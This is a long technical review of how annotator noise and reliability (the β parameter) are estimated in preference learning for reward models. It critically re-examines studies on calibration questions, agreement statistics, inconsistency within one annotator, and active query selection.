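There is better evidence that workers differ in stable ways when the work stays the same. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied people who wrote questions and answers about photographs for an online platform. Each task required 14 question-answer pairs, and other workers voted on whether each pair was correct. Hata and colleagues used a person's average accuracy on the first five tasks (70 pairs) to predict accuracy on the last tenth of that person's work.

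The prediction was off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points for predicting the overall average of 87.8% for everybody. If a worker's true accuracy stayed at 87.8%, a sample of 70 pairs would still miss it by about 3 points by chance. So five tasks predicted later quality about as well as a sample of that size could.

However, Hata and colleagues tested the prediction only on people who had completed at least 200 tasks, which excluded anyone who left early. Only 128 people had completed at least 100 tasks of this kind, and about half of them reached 200.

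The early and late tasks were also equally difficult, since the first five would include a proportionate share of any photographs a worker found hard. The result supports judging people on a sample of the actual work, but not on easier questions. Average accuracy differed between kinds of task, from about 97% for describing parts of an image to 88% for writing questions and answers. Twenty-five people had done at least 100 tasks of each of the three kinds in the study, so comparing their rankings across kinds would have been closer to a test of whether accuracy on easier tasks predicts accuracy on harder ones. Hata and colleagues mention this overlap only to show that the three groups of workers were largely separate.

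They also ran an experiment in which more than 1,100 workers judged whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Three of the 58 descriptions in each task were obviously right or wrong and served as calibration questions. To have their work accepted, workers had to get 70% or 96% of the calibration questions right, depending on the condition, and only some could see their score. Average scores were between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, and the pass mark had no significant effect on them. If every error came from guessing, workers guessed on 10% to 13% of the calibration questions.

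The higher pass mark did change who stayed. When people could see their scores, 200 of the 267 workers stopped after falling below 96%. A rule like this keeps the people who make the fewest slips on obvious questions. It would drive out careless experts, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would become more careful in response.

### Objective tests and subjective judgements

Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing Your Annotator*, did change the type of question. They first gave people two one-minute tests with known right answers, using a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen and then the pitch of a tone. The same people then watched 30 one-minute videos of shooting games and continuously rated how engaged the player seemed, a much more subjective judgement.

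Barthet and colleagues scored each person from −1 to 1 by how often their ratings moved in the same direction as a reference, and called anyone with a positive average reliable. For the videos, the reference was the median rating of the other people in the same group. The two tests correctly predicted whether 16 of the 20 participants would be reliable on the videos.

But ten of the participants were researchers or students at the authors' university and ten were online workers. All ten online workers had negative scores on both the tests and the videos. Nine of the ten university participants were reliable on the videos, but the tests classified only six of the ten correctly. Three failed the tests but were reliable on the videos, and one passed the tests but fell just below the threshold on the videos. Predicting that every university participant would be reliable and every online worker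 unreliable would have been right for 19 of the 20.

The tests therefore distinguished the groups without identifying the less reliable people within them. Equipment could explain some of the difference between the groups, because the university group all used the same machine and headphones in the same room. The median is also a weaker reference for the online workers, because someone who rates the videos carefully will not agree with the median of four people who rate them erratically. On a question as subjective as engagement, someone can also disagree with the median because they see the game differently.

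The two easy tests did not rank the online workers in the same way. Scores on brightness and pitch had a correlation of 0.89 among the university participants but −0.29 among the online workers, which was not statistically significant. Barthet and colleagues recruited 25 online workers and kept the ten with the highest average score across the two tests, so someone with a poor score on one needed a good score on the other to be included. This may have lowered the correlation. A designer who screens annotators this way will have the same difficulty checking the screening afterwards, because the people with low scores on both tests have been excluded.

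## How reliability varies with subject and type of question

Easy calibration questions rarely show which subjects an annotator knows well, because questions with answers obvious to everyone require no special knowledge. The nurse and the lawyer in the earlier example might both get perfect scores. Some models allow for differences in knowledge by giving each annotator a separate β for each subject, or even for each comparison. β can also vary with the form of the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that people's demonstrations of a task were noisier than their comparisons.

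### A β for each comparison

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with the two clips an annotator compares, a form of the heteroscedastic noise described earlier. The reward gap between the clips still comes from a single reward function that all annotators share, so a non-expert in this model wants the same thing as an expert and is only worse at recognising it.

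Each simulated annotator has a specialism, and β falls away from its centre in a bell curve:

β(A, B) = a × exp(−‖b × ([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²).

Here g(A) and g(B) describe the clips by whatever features expertise depends on, c is the centre of the specialism and b sets how narrow it is. The highest value β can take is a, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman set to 1. (The formula in the paper has no minus sign, but β would then rise with distance from the specialism.)

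The formula depends on both clips, so an annotator has to know about both to be reliable. Suppose the only relevant feature is speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. One annotator specialises in speeds around 0.2 and another in speeds around 0.8, and b is 2.5 for both. When the first annotator compares clips at speeds of 0.2 and 0.3, their β is 0.94, and they are right 87% of the time at a gap of 2. When either annotator compares a clip at 0.2 with one at 0.8, β is about 0.1, and they are right only 55% of the time at the same gap. Calibrating each annotator only within their own specialism would not reveal this drop in accuracy.

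The researchers tested the model with PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains agents from comparisons, on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated annotators with different areas of expertise answered the questions. The system chose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, pairs of similar clips, or pairs that scored well on both criteria. It then either asked an annotator at random or always asked the one with the highest β for that pair.

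Average final score over five runs, with standard deviation:

| Annotator | Pairs | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the expert more than tripled the walking score. It also nearly doubled the balancing score, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because the results varied widely and there were only five runs per condition. Choosing similar clips makes it more likely that both fall within one specialism. This seems to have hurt performance on the balancing task, possibly because an answer about two similar clips provides little information.

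The system in this simulation had every annotator's true β for every pair, which no real system has. Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose estimating expertise from how much a person's answers vary on similar questions, though their preliminary work suggested that this is difficult. They also invented the specialisms, so the results show how much a system can lose by ignoring expertise that varies this sharply, but not how sharply expertise varies among real people.

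### Choosing annotators by subject

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a coarser model in which each annotator has one β per topic, such as law or music. Their system chooses the question and the annotator together. For every possible combination it calculates

β² × q(1 − q) × (variance of the estimated gap),

where q is the chance of the answer "A", and it picks the combination with the highest value. The first two factors are the information that one answer carries about the gap, and the third is how unsure the system still is about that gap.

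Liu and colleagues prove that the annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative, as in the earlier example with a gap of 4. They conclude that questions about law should not go only to lawyers. For a given gap, β² × q(1 − q) is largest when β is about 2.4 divided by the gap, so the most informative annotator has a β of about 4.8 when the gap is 0.5, but only about 0.6 when the gap is 4.

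That advice depends on knowing how noisy non-lawyers are on legal questions. If a non-lawyer's β is 0.2 and the gap between two options is 4, they will choose the better option about 69% of the time. A system that uses a β of 0.6 for them will estimate from that rate a gap of only 1.3. General calibration questions cannot prevent this error because they don't measure the non-lawyer's β on legal questions.

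To test the method on real data, Liu and colleagues used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and gave each combination its own β, for 308 values in total. They estimated these values along with the reward from existing preference data, then held the β values fixed while the system selected 5,000 answers to learn from. A designer starting on a new topic would not have such preference data.

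The estimates also depend on assuming that all 14 groups are equally reliable on the first topic, because the researchers set β to 1 for every group there. Setting one group's β to 1 would have been enough to fix the scale, since all the groups share one reward function. Because each β describes a whole group, it also reflects differences in taste among the group's members.

The gains on PRISM were modest. Liu and colleagues used each learned reward to pick the best of two to four replies. The scores people had given the picked replies averaged 69.7 when the system had chosen both questions and annotators, and 68.7 when it had chosen both at random. With larger batches of questions, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3.

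A designer may not know in advance which topics matter. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) describes a method that finds them automatically by dividing the space of situations into regions and learning separately in each one how to use the available advisers. The method learns from the outcomes of past decisions, but preference learning rarely has an equivalent because nobody finds out later whether the annotator's pick was right.

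### Agreement between people

Most published reliability figures for preference data measure how much annotators agree with each other. Annotators can disagree because of differences in taste as well as noise, so a low figure does not imply that any individual annotator has a low β.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 pairs of chatbot replies with human judgements. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. They chose among six options, from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, scored from −3 to 3 without a zero. They could also reject both replies as invalid. The researchers set entry requirements for the specialist subjects and measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's κ:

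κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two people judging the same pair) / (average squared difference between two answers drawn at random).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Subject | Entry requirement | Pairs | κ | Standard deviation of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Standard | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
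| Code | Work in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

Agreement was almost identical in the first three subjects. The lower κ for other languages seems to come from how people used the scale. These annotators gave fewer strong judgements, so two answers drawn at random were closer together, and the same amount of disagreement produced a lower κ. Multiplying 1 − κ by twice the variance gives an average squared difference of about 0.83 for other languages and 0.87 for the general questions. (These values are approximate, because the standard deviations describe the combined judgement on each pair, not individual answers.)

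The κ values are high largely because of filtering. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest answers and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. If three people had picked among the six options at random, about 28% of the pairs would have passed this filter, and κ among those pairs would have been about 0.8. The annotators surely did better than chance, but a κ of 0.89 after filtering is very weak evidence of that.

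The table also cannot show how one person's reliability changes from a familiar subject to an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues recruited qualified people for each specialist subject so that nobody would have to judge replies they did not understand. Agreement may be equal across subjects only because this recruitment succeeded.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets without removing disagreements. One was HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, with about 12,000 pairs. They calculated a κ of 0.389, whereas Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for a filtered version. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, because the lower figure comes from separate scores for each reply and the higher one from direct comparisons.

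The other dataset was MultiPref, in which 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs, with two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers on each pair (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). κ across all four annotators was 0.268. This figure pools experts with crowdworkers, so it cannot show whether expertise improved agreement. A higher κ among the experts would not settle this either, since they may agree because they share a taste for technical detail.

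Annotators in MultiPref also stated whether their preference was slight or clear, and for HelpSteer2 Zhang and colleagues inferred this from the difference in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a clear preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. People had clear preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Closeness in value probably doesn't explain these disagreements, because people who find two replies almost equal should report slight preferences.

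Zhang and colleagues then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes, of which a pair could have several. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Mistakes in the replies, which some annotators may have missed, were a cause in only 14% and 24%. The researchers assigned these causes themselves and agreed with one another moderately (κ of about 0.6), but if they are even roughly right, most disagreement in these datasets is not noise.

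Some researchers estimate the error rate from the data with software. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, define an error probability that depends on the item:

ρ(x) = P(recorded judgement ≠ true preference | x).

They then used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. It flagged 4% of labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which comes from online forums. If 48% of the labels in a two-way choice were wrong, they would be hardly better than coin flips, so the program may have been unable to predict forum users' preferences. These percentages don't measure errors against a known truth or how inconsistently one person answers, so they are not estimates of the kind of annotator noise that β describes.

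### Errors on look-alike animals

When the right answer is known, errors are direct evidence of noise. In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) asked 20 student assistants to identify animals in about 10,500 photographs. The photographs covered 15 kinds of animal in four groups of look-alikes. They came from iNaturalist, a site where several users had confirmed the animal in each. Annotators used sliders to rate how likely each animal was, and the highest slider counted as their answer.

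Across more than 52,000 answers, the students were right 67% of the time. In most of their mistakes, they confused one animal with another in the same group of look-alikes. Someone who always recognised the group but guessed the animal would be right about 27% of the time, so the students were clearly doing more than guessing within the group. But a calibration question about telling apart two animals from different groups would have produced very few errors, so it would have been almost no help in estimating how often the same students confuse look-alikes.

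Herde and colleagues gave some students extra tutorials on particular groups of animals so that expertise would differ by subject. Accuracy averaged 65.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points across students. The confusion matrix, which counts how often each animal was mistaken for each of the others, pools all 20 students, so it shows which animals were hard to tell apart but not which students had trouble with which animals.

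The data could also be used to answer that question. Each student labeled about 2,600 photographs, or around 170 of each animal, enough to estimate one person's accuracy on one animal to within about seven percentage points. A preference dataset would need a similar number of labels per person and subject, along with known correct answers. Identifying animals depends only on knowledge, so the results apply best to comparisons that depend on a checkable fact, such as which of two replies gives the correct dose.

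### Inconsistency within one person

Asking the same person the same question twice rules out differences in taste between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100.

In PRISM they found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. (The paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all the cases, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of them differing by less than 15.)

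PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, but it had three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. Among 281 pairs of ratings, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. These differences reflect wording as well as random error, so they are an upper limit on random error alone.

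Four other pairs of requests differed in meaning, and the researchers considered one request in each pair clearly more harmful. These pairs come closest to questions with a known answer. In 8% of 392 cases, annotators rated the wrong request as more harmful by over 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently are still inconsistent on ambiguous ones. This is direct evidence against relying on easy questions, but it doesn't establish that the annotators' β was lower on the ambiguous items, because nobody knows the gaps between the options.

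### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators sometimes have no underlying preference, so some of this inconsistency is not noise. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were hardly related. People may also construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so a different wording may lead to a different answer.

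In the formal version of the argument, an annotator's preference between two options is 0 for one option, 1 for the other, or ∅ for no preference. The error rate is the chance that the answer differs from the preference. If the preference is ∅, every answer trivially differs from it but none is a mistake, so the error rate has no useful meaning. The same applies to the ρ(x) of Pan and colleagues, which presupposes a true preference for every item. A designer who measures 2% noise on easy questions and applies it to an item on which annotators have no preference would be estimating how often they misreport a preference they don't have.

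Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person's scores for an identical reply to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real attitude in 25 cases and constructed a preference on the spot in 14. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could consider that answer either balanced or evasive.

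These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular, because one criterion was whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar remarks ended up in the "no attitude" category. Some of the scores may differ simply because PRISM's annotators scored several replies to each prompt, so the same greeting could deserve a low score next to a warmer reply and a high score next to a useless one.

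Defenders of the standard approach can reply that a reward learner does not have to detect whether a preference exists, because it can treat the answer as having a β near zero and so ignore it. If people without a preference answer at random, this is correct, and it makes no practical difference whether their noise rate is "undefined".

The learner still has to identify which answers to treat this way. Suppose 100 answers to a comparison split evenly. If β = 1, the split implies that the options are almost equally good, with a gap of at most about 0.4 in either direction, while if β = 0, it implies nothing about the gap. The answers fit both assumptions equally well. Easy questions don't help tell them apart, because designers choose questions on which everyone has a preference.

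Repeating the question does not separate the two cases much better. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.5, an annotator who has a real preference will give the same answer twice 53% of the time, compared with 50% for one who answers at random. Telling them apart would take about 1,100 repeated questions. The distinction hardly matters for a close comparison, since one answer provides little information either way. It matters more when the gap is wide but the annotator cannot see it, because someone with the right expertise could still give an informative answer.

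The reply works less well for preferences that depend on the wording. Suppose 90% of answers favour A under one wording and 90% favour B under another. The pooled answers split evenly, as they would with β = 0. But if each answer is an independent draw, people who see the same wording twice repeat their answer 82% of the time, and people who see both wordings do so only 18% of the time. With β = 0, both figures would be 50%.

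A richer model could handle this by adding a wording term to the log-odds, much as Duffy and Smith allowed for people who favoured the left or the right line. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that they blur the difference between an uninformative answer and one that is informative only under a particular wording. They also object that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings. The less consistent half averaged about 13 points lower, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

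Part of that pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent annotators will tend to have high averages. But the objection about wording holds without this evidence. A learner can estimate the effect of wording only from answers collected under more than one wording, and most preference datasets use only one. If 90% of people choose A under that wording, the learner will infer a large gap between the options or a high β, even if the preference would reverse under a different wording.

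## What a wrong noise estimate does to a learned reward

Suppose a system considers it equally likely that option A is better than option B by 1 and that B is better than A by 1. Two annotators then both pick A. Under the logistic rule, each pick multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^β.

Suppose easy calibration questions gave β = 3 and two annotators pick A. The system then computes the odds that A is better as e⁶, or about 403 to 1, which is a probability of 99.75%. But β may be only 0.5 on this comparison, perhaps because it involves a trade-off. The odds should then be e, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of only 73%. An annotator with β = 0.5 picks the worse option 38% of the time, so two of them will both be wrong 14% of the time and both be right 39% of the time. When they agree, they will be wrong in 27% of cases, while the system's estimate is 0.25%.

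A system that can keep asking for answers will stop too early. The table shows the results when it collects independent answers until its confidence reaches 99.75%.

| Assumed β | True β | Lead at which it stops | Average number of answers | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 49 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 13 | almost none |

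A system that assumes too high a β makes errors about a hundred times as often as it predicts. When the assumed β is too low, its verdicts are right, but it collects six times as many answers as it needs.

### Fitting β to a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues studied both mistakes in a simulated grid of 100 coloured squares that an agent crosses to reach a goal. The reward gives each of four colours a value. A simulated person can demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the agent partway.

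To estimate β, the researchers gave the person four known rewards, one after another, and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then fitted β to this feedback by maximum likelihood.

Next they collected five pieces of feedback and used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward from them. They scored the inferred reward by regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent misses by following it. Regret is 0 if the agent does as well as it would with the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than chance.

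When the simulated people followed the logistic rule, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the inferred rewards were about as good as with the true β. A default of β = 1 did much worse when the feedback was very noisy, but about as well as the true β when the feedback was less noisy than β = 1 implies.

Ghosal and colleagues never varied difficulty within comparisons. They drew the calibration questions at random from the same kind of grid as the later questions, so the two sets were equally hard on average. Their results show the benefit of having the right β for a task, but not whether that β can be estimated from easy questions.

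### Why overestimating β does more harm

Three propositions in the paper explain the asymmetry. The first is that if people never make mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the system assumes, so underestimating β does no harm.

This claim is too strong as stated. The proof assumes the person picked the option with the highest true reward, but a different reward may put the same option even further ahead. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on safety, and two clips differ only by one unit of speed. The true gap is 0.6, so under an assumed β of 1 the person's answer has a probability of 65%. With weights of 1 and 0, the gap would be 1 and the probability 73%, so the wrong weights fit better. Questions about safety would help correct this, and in the simulations a low β did little harm to behaviour.

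The second proposition is that the system becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0 it ignores the answers, and as β approaches infinity it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best.

The third concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some amount, then

P(choice | true reward, β) ≤ exp(−β × amount).

Each mistake therefore counts against the true reward, and the penalty grows with the reward gap between the options and exponentially with the assumed β. Suppose two hypotheses both assign a reward gap of 4 to one pair of options and 0.5 to another, but disagree about which option in each pair is better. If the system assumes β = 3, one mistake on the first pair cancels eight correct answers on the second.

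Assuming that annotators answer some questions at random limits this damage. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of 10%. At that rate, one careless mistake cancels out only about two right answers, so a mistake on an obvious question no longer outweighs the close comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β made the inferred values of the colours less accurate but left the agent's behaviour about as good. They point out that adding a constant to every value can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Caution may also help explain this result, because they averaged all the rewards the system still considered possible. In the opening example, after two picks for A, a system that assumes β = 0.5 estimates an average gap of 0.46, while one that assumes β = 3 estimates 0.995. If A really is better by 1, the first estimate is much less accurate, but both systems choose A.

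They advise erring on the side of a low β when no good estimate is available. A designer who has only easy questions would then assume a lower β than the one estimated from those questions.

### People with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made systematic errors. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of a route, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All of them followed the logistic rule with β = 1, but applied it to their own distorted view of each option's value.

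Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for those who focused on intense moments. When people with both biases demonstrated routes, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting did not help for optimistic people. It also helped when short-sighted people gave comparisons, though over a narrower range of the bias. It hardly helped when they stopped the agent.

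The researchers then used unlimited simulated demonstrations to check how much the fitted β changed from one reward to another. It varied little under short-sightedness and more under optimism. This is their closest result to a test of whether β carries over, since a β that depends on the reward used for calibration will be wrong for other rewards. A stable β did not guarantee accurate inference, however. For extremely short-sighted people, β hardly varied and the logistic rule fitted well, but the system still inferred the reward poorly because many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

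*Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with systems that always assumed the logistic rule with β = 10, which describes someone who seldom makes a large mistake. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. For example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead may walk towards a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A system that assumes β = 10 infers that the distant reward cannot be much better, and asking the same person again would only make it more confident in this conclusion.

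### Seven people on a grid

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see both routes, the value of each colour and the number of steps on each colour, so they could work out the right answer with simple arithmetic.

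| Feedback | Did fitting β help? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| System chooses between the two | Yes | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the choice of β made little difference there. The comparisons were like easy calibration questions, so the study can't show what happens when comparisons are hard. The p-values may also be too low, because each person contributed five trials, which are not independent, and the researchers do not mention adjusting for this.

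### Choosing the wrong questions

An active learner also uses β to decide what to ask. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres a second. Volume removal, a popular method, looks for the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses, so it may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under this method.

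They choose questions by information gain instead, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | reward).

H is again entropy, here in bits, so its maximum is 1 for two options. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards the robot considers possible. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person finds obvious, while a question comparing two identical clips scores zero.

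The researchers tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method produced them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The second term depends on β, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. Suppose two hypotheses make opposite predictions about two questions, and the system assumes β = 3 for both:

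| Question | Gap | True β | Information the system expects | Information with the true β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | 0.5 | 3 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Hard to judge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 bits | 0.04 bits |

The system will ask the second question because it predicts a clear answer, even though the first would provide about seven times as much information. It will then give the noisy answer too much weight. As the assumed β rises further, the second term of the formula shrinks towards zero for any pair that is not exactly tied. Information gain then depends only on the robot's uncertainty, which is the weakness of volume removal that Bıyık and colleagues set out to fix.

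A wrong β can also make a robot stop asking questions too soon. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot maximising information gain minus a penalty for each question should stop when no remaining question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 bits per question. After two annotators have agreed on the hard question, a system that assumes β = 3 calculates that a third answer would provide about 0.01 bits, so it stops. With the true β of 0.5, a third answer would provide about 0.03 bits, so the system should continue.

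The problem is worse for a system that learns how people weigh several attributes. If all of its hypotheses count lower rent and a shorter commute as good, they agree on which flat is better whenever one dominates the other. With a high β, they also predict the answer with near certainty, so the system learns almost nothing by asking. Only trade-offs can distinguish the hypotheses well. An active learner will therefore ask mostly about trade-offs, where a β measured on dominated options is most likely to be too high.

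Bıyık and colleagues also tried a penalty that favours clips that differ mainly in one feature, since people may find those easier to interpret. This could steer a system away from asking about complicated trade-offs. But they used it to test their stopping rule with simulated users, so they did not measure whether it made real people's answers less noisy.

Ghosal and colleagues found that β also affects which type of feedback a system should request. If people are equally noisy when giving demonstrations and comparisons, comparisons are more informative at low β and less informative at high β. A noisy demonstrator has many uninformative routes to choose from, while a comparison can limit the choice to two informative ones. Ghosal and colleagues therefore object to fixed rules such as starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, which they attribute to *Learning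 Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) among others.

They separated the two uses of β by giving a system the correct values for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the agent and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. The correct values were particularly important for choosing questions there, because the default made comparisons look much less useful than they were, so a low β is not always the safe choice. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every type of feedback, and demonstrations were the least noisy. The system mostly asked for demonstrations even with the wrong β, so the correct values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

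### Noise that depends on similarity or on the gap

Some methods try to find and repair wrong answers without estimating β. Most of them assume errors are equally likely on every comparison. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested what happens when errors cluster on certain comparisons. They trained simulated robots to walk or run and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers.

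One of their noise functions makes errors more likely when two clips are similar:

P(answer reversed) = min(1, 1/d²),

where d is the distance between the clips, calculated from the robot's recorded states and actions. At a distance of 5 the chance is 4%, and at a distance of 2 it is 25%. Another version measures the distance between summaries of the clips produced by a neural network.

Their margin-dependent noise instead reverses the required share of answers, starting with the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the smallest gaps in reward. Because the model changes during training, the affected pairs change too. Hybrid versions combine the margin with similarity, or with how much the clips differ in some feature, such as the force on the robot's joints.

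The researchers mainly tested RIME, which was state of the art for uniform noise. RIME keeps answers that its reward model would have predicted and reverses those to which the model gives a very low probability. Its final score was lower with clustered errors than with the same share of errors spread at random in 65 of 96 combinations of task, noise rate and noise type. This count may overstate the difficulty of clustered errors, because for one hybrid noise type the researchers tried several settings and reported the "optimum" one, apparently meaning the most harmful.

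RIME's approach works best when errors occur on pairs with wide gaps. If the reward model gives A a 98% chance of being picked, the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 3.9 for an answer of B and 0.02 for an answer of A. If the model gives A a 55% chance, the values are 0.8 and 0.6, so a wrong answer is hard to distinguish from a right one. The logistic rule implies that most human errors will occur on close pairs like this.

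The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, which does not try to correct errors, on a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over five runs.

| Answers reversed | RIME, 20% | PEBBLE, 20% | RIME, 40% | PEBBLE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 555 | 584 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 568 | 539 | 270 | 231 |
| Smallest predicted gaps | 455 | 488 | 2 | 188 |
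| Similar clips and small gaps | 508 | 634 | 0 | 280 |

With 40% of answers reversed at random, RIME did better than PEBBLE. When the errors fell on the smallest predicted gaps, RIME learned almost nothing, while PEBBLE still made some progress. Individual runs varied widely, but on this task PEBBLE also did better at error rates of 10% and 30% for both noise types in the last two rows.

The result does not hold for every task. Across all the clustered noise types tried with both methods, PEBBLE had the higher final score in 18 of 28 cases for the cheetah, but in only 8 of 28 for a two-legged walker and 4 of 28 for a four-legged one. Li and colleagues judge RIME more harshly, reporting that it was not consistently the best in 94%, 63% and 56% of cases on the three tasks. But they compared it with three other methods at once, and if all four were equally good, each would fail to come first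 75% of the time.

These experiments also simulate worse errors than a low β can produce. An annotator with β = 0 picks the worse option half the time, but margin-dependent noise reverses every answer when the margin is below its threshold, and similarity noise reverses every answer when the options are closer than a distance of 1. The simulated annotators are therefore reliably wrong on some pairs, and more answers would make the system more certain of the wrong result. Real annotators might behave this way when a fluent reply hides a mistake, but probably not when two options are merely close.

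In a further experiment on the two-legged walker, the researchers assumed they knew that errors were more common on similar clips and what share of the labels were wrong. They discarded that share of the data, starting with the most similar pairs, and RIME performed better at every noise rate. When they did not know the share, discarding the most similar half of the pairs still helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%.

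### When the error does no harm

Choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little. If an annotator picks the worse option 38% of the time, the average loss per question is 0.19 when the options differ in value by 0.5, but 1.5 when they differ by 4. An error rate measured on easy questions may therefore be badly wrong for close comparisons without causing much loss, but the same misestimate can cause a large loss when a comparison is difficult despite a wide gap in value.

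One experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates errors that do little harm. The researchers asked vision-language models which of two images showed a pole standing more upright on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet an agent trained on its answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread at random. Scores closer to zero are better, and the largest model, with 0.8% errors, led to −46. Most of the small model's errors involved poles leaning at similar angles, so the agent could still learn to avoid large tilts, which is most of what the task requires.

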